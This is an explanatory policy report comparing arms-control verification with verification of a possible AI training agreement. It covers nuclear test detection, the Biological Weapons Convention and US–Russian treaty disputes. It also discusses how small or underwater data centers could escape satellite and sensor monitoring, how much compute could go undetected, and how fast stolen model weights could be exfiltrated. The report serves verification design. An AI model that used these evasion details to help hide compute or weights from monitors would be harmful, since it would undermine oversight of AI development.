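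The Semipalatinsk formula converts a magnitude of 2.75 to a yield of about 5 tons for an ordinary buried explosion. If someone had muffled the explosion, the yield could have been hundreds of tons or more. A small earthquake could also have caused the signal. An inspection might have settled the question. The treaty provides for inspections, as Baker notes, but they cannot begin until it comes into force.

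Baker knows of no major failure by the monitoring network. That is a good record for detecting tests of a kiloton or more, but it doesn't prove that every government has obeyed a ban on explosions of any size. The smallest nuclear experiments release less energy than a few kilograms of ordinary explosive, and distant seismometers cannot detect them. Whether this matters depends on how much a country can learn from such tests, which is why some supporters of the treaty consider its verification adequate and some opponents do not.

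### How small a data center can satellites find?

The closest equivalent for AI is the size below which a data center blends in with other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten put this at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can mostly find larger sites if nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller ones are much harder to detect.

Cooling equipment is the main reason large data centers are easier to detect than small ones. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs large chillers or cooling towers. A cooling tower looks unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter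 container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

The number of places to check also rises when the search includes smaller sites. The 2023 estimate is 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. Electricity records don't single out the smallest sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power. Large data centers can also resemble cryptocurrency mines. US officials identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

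The 10-megawatt figure rests on thin evidence from one small open study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognize data centers in satellite pictures. The software found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to locate the detection limit precisely, and finding every large site does not show how many other buildings the software would mistake for data centers across a whole country.

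Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study shows what is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't prove that smaller sites are undetectable. Intelligence agencies have sharper images and other sources. But the 10-megawatt figure assumes that the owner isn't hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think monitors could rule out that a government was hiding an undeclared data center with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

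### Underwater data centers

Some people have worried that a state could put its chips on the seabed. Companies have already put servers there for ordinary computing. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed cylinder off the Orkney Islands that used 240 kilowatts. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A Chinese company, Highlander, now runs commercial modules off Hainan.

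*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a far larger case, an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents using 150 to 200 megawatts. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable but maintenance would be a severe problem. On land, technicians constantly reconnect cables and replace parts during a large training run. A sealed cluster would need enormous redundancy or difficult underwater repairs.

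Distant sensors would probably not find such a cluster once it was working. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most coastal waters its heat would change the surface temperature by less than the normal variation of about 0.3 to 0.5°C. A listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to pick up the hum of its electrical equipment. Territorial waters extend about 22 kilometers from shore, so placing the device would usually require the country's permission or a covert mission. Because ships and wind farms make similar sounds, monitors might need to survey the seabed with sonar to confirm what they had heard. These are rough estimates, and nobody has tried to detect a cluster of this size.

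Monitors would have a better chance of detecting a seabed data center during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables that the cluster would need. Analysts could track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the pressure vessels. Repairs would also bring ships back to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a secret data center is much less likely to be on the seabed than on land.

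### How much could an undetected site compute?

Whether a 10-megawatt detection limit is good enough depends on what the agreement prohibits. The table assumes that H100 chips run at 40% of full speed.

| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months |
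| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years |

Satellites are reasonably well suited to verifying a ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP. They would probably overlook a site with 1,000 chips, but that site would need most of a year to break the rule, which leaves more time to discover it through informants and purchase records. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the strictest proposal, the same site could break the rule in a month.

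Koopmanschap and Barten expect this gap to widen because, as limits fall and chips become more efficient, violations will be possible in ever smaller buildings. Developers are also learning to train one model across several distant sites. An agreement that covered only sites visible to satellites could push forbidden training into smaller ones, much as the 1963 treaty left governments free to keep testing underground.

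A more basic limit of the comparison with nuclear tests is that seismometers detect the violation itself, while satellites can detect only a building that could be used for one. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away, whether or not anyone suspected the site, and seismologists can reanalyze the recordings years later with better methods. A training run produces no such signal, because a data center gives off much the same heat whatever work its chips are doing.

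Large data centers are easier to detect than nuclear tests in one respect, because satellites have months to photograph them during construction, while a test is over in a fraction of a second. But if a building was already full of chips when the agreement began, monitors might have no construction to watch.

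## What happened when a weapons ban had no verification?

The governments that banned biological weapons in 1972 set up no system for checking on each other, and distant sensors can't detect germs being grown for a weapon. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Like the later chemical treaty, the convention bans a purpose rather than a list of substances.

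The convention doesn't require declarations and has no inspectors. Under the U.S. Department of State's text of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, a member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, but the convention gives the complainant no way to collect any. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and the Soviet Union was one of them.

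### Why governments signed it anyway

Britain proposed the ban in 1969. Its disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, told the other negotiators that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible" (Feakes 2023, *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*). He explained that weapons makers and medical researchers need mostly the same germs, and that a building the size of a small house or large garage could produce a militarily significant quantity.

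The accounting that inspectors use for plutonium also doesn't work for germs. A bacterium that divides every half hour would have about 280 trillion descendants after a day, given enough food and space. A laboratory that keeps one vial can rebuild a stockpile it has destroyed, so inspectors who measure the stock learn little about what its owner could make.

Governments went ahead partly because they thought they were giving up little. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons unconditionally in November 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and many officers considered germs slow and unpredictable. American officials argued that the ban on biological weapons should come first, because many states kept chemical weapons as a deterrent and would want reliable assurance about their rivals before giving them up.

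Non-aligned states asked for stringent verification, but negotiators postponed the question because of Cold War tensions, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). Britain's draft had provided for investigations of alleged use, but the final text was weaker. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the convention by 110 votes to none, France abstained, partly because it found the international controls inadequate.

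### The Soviet program

At about the time Nixon closed the American biological weapons program, the Soviet government decided to establish a large one based on new biotechnology, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the program grew to five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants with civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program.

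In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Anthrax can spread that way, and some Western scientists found the story plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then took a team to the city to work out where the victims had been on April 2, 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometers away. The team calculated that less than a gram of spores might have been enough to cause the deaths. Investigators could have found this pattern in 1979, but the convention gave nobody the right to visit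 the city.

Insiders exposed the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, left for the United States in 1992. If the program's staff averaged 30,000 over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, they worked about 450,000 person-years before a senior scientist revealed it. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes informants will expose a secret AI project. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programs depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Employees of most AI companies can talk to outsiders far more easily than Soviet scientists could, but staff on a secret military project might not be able to.

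Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own compliance. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly running a program too, until he joined a Soviet visit to American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. Earlier visits might not have changed Soviet policy, but they would have made it harder to justify to the people carrying it out.

### The Trilateral visits

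After Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment, including chambers for testing aerosols, that fit poorly with the civilian work their hosts described. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on a program of mutual visits, which would start with nonmilitary sites and extend to military ones once the three governments had settled the rules.

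Western teams went to several more civilian sites in Russia. Russian teams visited plants in the United States and Britain, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. One of these, in Indiana, had been built to make germ weapons during the Second World War, and the Russians reportedly treated features left over from that time as suspicious.

The visits stopped in the mid-1990s because the governments never agreed on rules for military sites. Russia insisted on equal treatment, although nobody had produced comparable evidence against the other two countries. Western inspectors never entered the Russian Defense Ministry's main biological institutes. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* still reports considerable uncertainty about how much of the Soviet program Russia dismantled.

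### The protocol that failed

Members of the convention had meanwhile tried to make up for its lack of verification by agreeing in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. In most years since, fewer than half have sent one. The number has risen to roughly 100 of nearly 190 members in recent years, but nobody checks the reports and many are not public.

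In 1992 and 1993 a group of government experts, known as VEREX, studied whether any scientific or technical measures could show that a state was breaking the ban. It examined 21 measures, from satellite pictures and monitoring of scientific publications to interviews, audits and sampling inside laboratories. It concluded that some would strengthen the convention and could increase confidence in compliance to varying degrees, but not that they could reliably find a hidden program.

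Governments began negotiating a protocol in 1995. By early 2001 their draft had 23 articles and about 1,100 pairs of square brackets marking disputed wording. In April the chairman offered a compromise text, whose structure Feakes compares to that of the chemical treaty.

| | Convention without the protocol | Compromise text of 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yearly reports with no legal force | Required every year if a state met any of six criteria |
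| Visits | None | Visits to randomly selected declared sites, and others to clear up questions or give help |
| Suspected violations | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council | Investigations in the field or at a suspected facility |
| Organization | None; a small UN support unit since 2006 | A new body similar to the OPCW |

On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the chairman's draft. Other governments knew that Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the whole negotiating format as well, according to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. Some other governments also opposed using the draft even as a basis for talks, and many wanted changes to it.

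### Could inspectors have caught anyone?

American officials argued that the protocol would not help them detect cheating, because a weapons program could be small and use the same equipment as a vaccine plant. They also said that visits would endanger biodefense work and business secrets. American drug companies agreed, whereas the chemical industry had supported the treaty banning chemical weapons. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and a visitor might take a sample of the strain with a swab.

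That September, *The New York Times* revealed that a Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment to see whether a terrorist could build one unnoticed. The plant produced only harmless relatives of anthrax. The project supported the argument that such plants are hard to detect. It also showed that the United States had done biodefense work it would have had trouble explaining to inspectors.

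Supporters replied that even imperfect checks would deter some cheating, because a government with a secret program would have to either declare the site and risk a visit or leave it off the list, in which case the site's discovery alone would reveal a violation. Supporters also complained that the chairman had weakened the text to satisfy the United States, which then rejected it as too weak.

Several governments had tested the idea. In 1993 Canada and the Netherlands held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. Governments that ran such trials generally reported that inspectors could learn useful things without exposing trade secrets. But the hosts had nothing to hide, so the trials are weak evidence of how inspectors would have done against a cheater.

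Iraq was a harder test of inspections. UN inspectors first visited its Al Hakam plant in 1991, and Iraq said the plant made animal feed. In 1995 inspectors learned from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients in which bacteria grow. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it, and its hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. That July, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive program and produced biological agents in bulk. It denied having filled any weapons with them, then admitted it in August after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programs, defected. Inspectors can expose a biological weapons program, but in Iraq this took four years and far more access than the protocol would have provided.

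### Back on the agenda

The convention's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. By February 2026 they broadly agreed that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the United States wanted to concentrate on the bans on making and keeping weapons, while some members also wanted to verify the promise to share peaceful biotechnology.

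By the end of August, delegates had at least informally agreed on 93.5% of the working group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). None of it is binding unless they accept the whole text, and the last scheduled session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026. The Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even agreement would only start another discussion of verification, 55 years after the convention opened for signature.

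President Trump gave the subject an unexpected boost in September 2025 when he promised the UN "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), American officials who explained the idea in Geneva that December discussed many uses of AI but barely connected it to verification. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) doubts that AI can make up for the missing verification but sees a political opening. AI could, for example, search public information for hints of a weapons program.

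### Has the unverified ban done any good?

The best evidence that the convention helped is that biological weapons spread less widely than many commentators had feared, which CBW Events partly credits to the treaty. No government now openly claims a right to have them. But armies had doubts about biological weapons before 1972, so some governments might have avoided them without a treaty. The ban also has not stopped every government. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) describes Russia and North Korea as having active offensive programs.

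The convention helped with enforcement once other evidence appeared. In 1990 Britain and the United States could tell Gorbachev that his government was breaking a treaty it had signed, rather than just doing something they disliked. The formal complaint procedure has been much less useful. Russia first used it in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories, and only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

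A ban can also make governments feel safer than they are. That danger may be greater with weak inspections than with none, because weak inspections can give a cheater a clean report to show. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret program, and an inspection would find such a program 30% of the time. If inspectors never raise false alarms, the chance of a program after a clean inspection is:

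0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

The inspection should therefore reassure the government only slightly, but "inspectors found nothing" sounds much more reassuring than a drop from 20% to 15%. This is a good reason to publish the odds of detection along with the results, but a weaker reason to refuse inspections, since a 30% chance of exposure might deter a government with a lot to lose.

Governments also have options between a full inspection system and none. Littlewood (2023), in *The Ad Hoc Group in hindsight*, favors incremental and mixed approaches and warns against treating the choice as one between legally binding verification and no verification.

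### How much is AI like biology?

A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can make vaccines or weapons, just as a server can do permitted or forbidden work. Someone who destroys their bacteria or model weights but keeps one vial or copy can reproduce the rest. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that critics object to the analogy because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is digital and hard to detect. For finished models, the ban on biological weapons is probably a closer precedent than nuclear arms control.

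Training a large model takes much more conspicuous equipment than making biological weapons. Mulley's garage could hold enough fermenters for a weapons program, but a 12-meter container with 100 H100 chips would need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that many steps in the AI supply chain can be performed by only one to three companies, while each type of item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. This advantage for verification would shrink if dangerous models came to need much less computing.

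The politics are less favorable for an agreement on AI than they were for one on biological weapons. Nixon could give up biological weapons without waiting for Soviet inspections because he had nuclear weapons and thought biological ones added little. The United States and China both see advanced AI as a source of economic and military power, so a government that stopped training while its rival continued could lose a great deal. Governments can make unverified promises more easily when neither side much wants what the promise forbids. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and they set up no way to check compliance.

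## Did disputes over compliance end arms control treaties?

Of the main US–Russian nuclear treaties, only the INF Treaty may have ended because of a dispute over compliance. It might have lasted without the dispute, although both governments had other reasons to want it gone. The United States cited Russian violations when it left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, but a government that catches a rival breaking a treaty still has to decide whether to stay in it.

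### Where governments took their complaints

The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) traces the idea of a permanent channel for such disagreements to the first session of the SALT talks in 1969. The two governments created the commission in 1972, and Soviet officials later used it to complain about the shelters over American silos. Each side appointed a commissioner, who could bring experts. The commission's regulations barred either side from publishing the proceedings without the other's consent. A government could therefore explain itself, or quietly stop a disputed activity, without appearing to back down. But the commission had no judge, and it could settle a dispute only if both sides agreed.

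The United States and the Soviet Union resolved compliance disputes reasonably well in the 1970s. In 1973, for example, the United States noticed what looked like extra missile silos under construction, which SALT I prohibited. Soviet officials said they were launch control centers, and later intelligence supported that explanation. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, notes that most early American complaints about missile defense involved gray areas, which the two sides clarified in agreed statements on points such as what counted as a missile defense test.

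The commission mattered less after 1981. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played down its role, while accusations in the press of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. Later treaties had similar bodies: the Special Verification Commission for the INF Treaty, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission for START I, and the Bilateral Consultative Commission for New START.

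### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted large radars because a nationwide missile defense would need them and they take years to build. Any new radar for early warning of a missile attack had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory.

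The American commissioner, Richard Ellis, privately asked his Soviet counterpart to halt construction, according to a secret report that Gertz (1985) described in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*. The Soviet commissioner refused, saying the radar would track spacecraft and help verify agreements on the use of space. The treaty exempted radars built for those purposes. Ellis replied that the radar pointed the wrong way to follow Soviet crewed flights, looked like known early-warning radars, and filled an obvious gap in their coverage.

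Some Soviet officials knew that the radar violated the treaty. In an internal note of December 1986, Katayev (1986), an arms control adviser in Moscow, conceded this, explaining that the radar's antenna faced inward. The Soviet Union continued to deny the violation publicly for almost three more years.

In the *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), American officials said they could not conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. They also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the radar into an international space research center, according to Asia Times, but Washington did not accept. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation", according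 to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet Union dismantled it, and the two countries signed START I in 1991.

American officials were right that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty, but they were probably wrong to suspect that it was preparation for a nationwide missile defense. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) cites two former Soviet experts who said the military chose the inland site to save money, because a legal site in the far north had harsh weather and no infrastructure. Proof that a government broke a rule doesn't show why it did so, and the right response may depend on the reason.

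### How the ABM Treaty ended without a violation

The Reagan administration had used Krasnoyarsk to argue for building its own missile defenses. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed in 1989 that the Soviet admission removed this justification. But many American politicians still wanted the defenses.

In the 1990s the argument shifted to which missile defenses the treaty covered. It limited defenses against long-range missiles but not against shorter-range ones, and the United States was developing a system, THAAD, that was close to the boundary between the two. Podvig writes that American negotiators proposed in 1993 to permit any system that had not been tested against a target faster than 5 km per second. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors to 3 km per second. While the talks continued, the Pentagon reversed its earlier finding and declared that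 THAAD complied with the treaty. Testing began in April 1995. The agreements that the two governments signed in 1997 did not settle the status of faster interceptors.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. He used the treaty's withdrawal clause, which let either side leave if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. He cited the danger of missiles from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. The treaty had therefore survived a serious violation, which the Soviet Union corrected, and ended when the United States no longer wanted its limits.

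### The missile that broke the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ban also covered cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. But the treaty let either side test one with a range of more than 500 km from a fixed launcher on land if it was meant to be launched from ships or aircraft. American intelligence officials say Russia exploited this exception. It tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one. Neither kind of test looked illegal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile.

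This helps explain why the accusation took so long. American officials believe the tests began around 2008, and by the end of 2011 they had serious concerns. They raised the matter privately with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in July 2014. They would not name the missile in public until November 2017, and Russia said it didn't know which one they meant. Once they named it, Russia acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly far enough to violate the treaty.

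The treaty's commission met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again a year later, but didn't settle the dispute. Inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side had a right to examine the other's missiles. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers the missile's canister and launcher, and said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. American officials stayed away because looking at a parked launcher can't show how far a missile flies.

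Russia also accused the United States of violations, saying that American missile defense launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, since warships used the same type of launcher for Tomahawks. The United States answered that the Romanian site lacked the necessary software and equipment. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the American military fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family. The test didn't prove that the Romanian site could do the same, but it made the Russian complaint look more reasonable.

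Russia also argued that large armed drones were cruise missiles under the treaty, which defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. American officials replied that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return and land. The negotiators had little reason to address this question in 1987, because such drones barely existed.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it ended on August 2, 2019. NATO governments backed the American finding, and Trump would have had much more trouble winning their support without a Russian violation. But the wish to leave predated the dispute. President Putin complained in 2007 that other countries were building missiles that Russia had given up. In 2011, three years before the United States publicly accused Russia, John Bolton argued that the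 United States should leave unless China accepted the same limits. Bolton was Trump's national security adviser when Trump announced the withdrawal. Michael Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk, guesses that Russian generals wanted back what Gorbachev had conceded, and that the violation let both militaries recover weapons they had lost.

The Obama administration stayed in the INF Treaty for two and a half years after it accused Russia of violating it, so the violation did not make withdrawal inevitable. A different American president might have stayed longer, though few would have stayed indefinitely while Russia deployed the banned missile. Baker cites the development of a banned missile as an example of the serious violation attempts that the strongest nuclear verification systems have detected, but in the INF case detecting the violation was easier than persuading Russia to end it.

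### How New START ran out

New START allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments used it in 2021, so the treaty had to end in February 2026 with or without disputes over compliance. The disputes determined how much of it was still in operation by then.

In August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume inspections after the pandemic, Russia closed its bases to inspectors. It said that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from traveling, which American officials denied. In November it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission. The State Department found Russia in noncompliance in January 2023 for refusing both the inspections and the meeting. As with Iran, these refusals could be proven without secret evidence.

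Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on February 21, 2023. He mainly complained about American support for Ukraine, including help with Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. He also said that any future talks should take account of British and French nuclear weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, since the treaty had no provision for one, and later withheld its own data in return. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

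The two governments already had an unresolved technical dispute over how the United States had met the limits. It had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines and converted 41 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Russia said it could not confirm that these changes were permanent. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis partly supports this complaint, saying in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) that the navy's changes to the tubes seemed fairly reversible. At eight warheads per missile, reopening all 56 tubes would make room for 448 more warheads. But Russia had tolerated this problem for years before it shut out inspectors, so the war in Ukraine is a much better explanation for the suspension.

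Shortly before the expiry, Putin offered to respect the main limits for another year. Lewis and Stein point out that this would have kept the numerical limits but none of the definitions or verification, so each side could have decided for itself what counted toward them. Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Moscow says Washington never replied. American officials have denied reports that the two sides informally agreed to keep observing the limits, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). At the end of September 2026, there was no sign that either side had deployed extra warheads or launchers, though a small increase would be hard to notice without inspections.

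According to Reuters, Trump wants a replacement that includes China, which has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing arsenals. Russia wants Britain and France included if China is. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting might become a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). In December the Arms Control Association found that no negotiations were under way.

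### Is this a training run?

An AI agreement could easily run into a dispute like the one over THAAD. Suppose it caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and another 5 × 10²⁴ to run an older model that writes practice solutions for the new one to learn from. The developer is under the cap if only the first figure counts, but 30% over if both do. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether to count the second figure, and a company could release several models while they argued.

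A commission could write agreed statements on such cases, as the Standing Consultative Commission did, but only if it met often and could bind companies while a case was pending. Otherwise each government would be tempted to approve its own companies' projects first and negotiate later, as the Pentagon did with THAAD.

Negotiators could also choose a rule that leaves less to interpret. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how much computing power a party owns requires no evidence of what the chips are doing. Inspectors would only have to check the declared chips and look for hidden ones. Under a rule about training, inspectors would have to distinguish training from everything else a data center does, including scientific work unrelated to AI. The owner could run that scientific work on less specialized chips, or let inspectors classify it from its code or its pattern of data traffic.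 But an ownership cap would restrict harmless uses too, so companies would oppose it more strongly.

### Evidence that nobody can publish

American officials were slow to name the 9M729 partly because details could have shown Russia how they had learned about it. An accusation that a country had broken an AI agreement might depend on even more fragile sources, such as an employee or access to a company's network. If the accuser published a stolen log of a training run, the other government could call it a forgery, close the leak within hours, and arrest the employee who supplied it.

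Other governments would have good reason to ask for proof, because an accuser can be honestly mistaken. The American charge about the size of Soviet nuclear tests, for example, probably rested on too small a correction for geology. The accuser could use its secret information only to choose where to send inspectors, as intelligence agencies have done with the IAEA, and then publicly cite what the inspectors found. This requires inspection rights to still be in force when the dispute begins, and those under the INF Treaty had already ended.

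### How quickly would governments have to respond?

Diplomats had time to deal with the Krasnoyarsk radar because radars are slow to build. The United States found it in 1983 and expected it to begin working by 1988. A rule against building certain data centers would leave similar time to resolve disputes, but a rule against training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would not, because a data center with 10,000 H100 chips could finish one in 29 days. It could have completed more than 60 in a row between the public accusation over the 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty.

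Baker and colleagues suggest five increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous findings but give no timetable. The last column of this table adds an illustrative timetable for a suspected 29-day run.

| Response | Closest equivalent in the INF dispute | Possible timing for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Private talks from May 2013 | Answer due within 24 hours |
| Investigate the suspicious site or activity more closely | None; inspections had ended in 2001 | Days 2–4 |
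| Use more intrusive methods, if necessary reading the code | Russia's display of January 2019, which the United States did not attend | Days 5–7 |
| Shut down some or all of the computing while the investigation continues | None; Russia went on deploying the missile | From day 2 if the answer is unsatisfactory |
| Impose a partial penalty, or a full one with some probability | US export restrictions on two Russian companies in December 2017 | After day 7 |

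Baker and colleagues present the shutdown as an emergency measure for extreme cases. For a short training run, it would probably have to come much earlier, because inspectors who start on day 25 may otherwise finish after training ends. Idling 10,000 H100s would directly cost about $480,000 a day, at the price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. Shutting down all the computing that the five largest American owners held at the end of 2025 would cost nearly $700 million a day, before counting the harm to customers. So the power to demand a shutdown should apply to particular sites. A shutdown also works only at known sites, since nobody can confirm that a hidden data center is off.

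A rival could abuse this power by accusing a competitor every month. One safeguard would be to make the accuser shut down an equal amount of its own computing until the investigation ends. That would discourage frivolous accusations, though it would favor whichever party had more chips to spare.

Partial penalties address a different problem, in which a government commits many small violations and never leaves conclusive proof of any. Suppose the government gains 10 from each violation and would lose 50 from a full penalty. If other governments punish only proven violations, it always gains by cheating. If each violation produces an ambiguous finding that carries a 30% chance of the full penalty, it loses an average of 15 per violation, more than it gains. But an honest government with poor records could also produce ambiguous findings and would face the same 30% chance, so governments would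 probably accept such a rule only if they trusted their own companies' bookkeeping.

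## Where does AI software differ from everything these treaties checked?

The nuclear, missile and chemical treaties limit physical things. A state that wants more of them has to make more, so inspectors can watch the factories and the stockpiles. Germs don't fit this pattern because they multiply. AI models don't fit it either, and training and running them raise problems that germs don't.

### Controlling production without controlling the stock

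If a state stops producing plutonium, its stock no longer grows, and inspectors who know its past output can estimate how much it has. A ban on training limits the number of different models in the same way, but the owner of one model can make a thousand copies in a day. Inspectors who had watched every training run would still not know how many copies existed or who had them.

Some of those copies are already beyond control. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that many advanced models are at least partly open, so people can download, copy and modify them. Hatz cites earlier research that found no direct nuclear parallel to releasing trained weights, a step that could undermine controls on hardware. Normally an old model loses value as better ones appear. But if an agreement stopped progress, a stolen copy of the best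 model would remain one of the best for as long as the agreement lasted.

The main reply is that a copy is useless without chips. Take a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights) that uses 100 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. It needs about two operations per parameter used, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An H100 at 40% of full speed could therefore produce:

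(10¹⁵ × 0.4) / (2 × 10¹¹) = 2,000 tokens per second

Real systems usually achieve less. An H100 also has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the two-terabyte file takes at least 25 H100s unless the owner compresses it. If each copy of the model works at 50 tokens per second, 100 chips could run about 4,000 copies at once and 10,000 chips about 400,000. Limiting chips would therefore do a lot to prevent a stolen model from replacing a large workforce, but little to prevent someone from asking it for help with one weapon.

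Operators could make theft harder by limiting a data center's outgoing connection. But at the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would send its customers about 80 megabytes of text per second. A connection that fast could carry the two-terabyte file in about seven hours.

### The same ability for less computing

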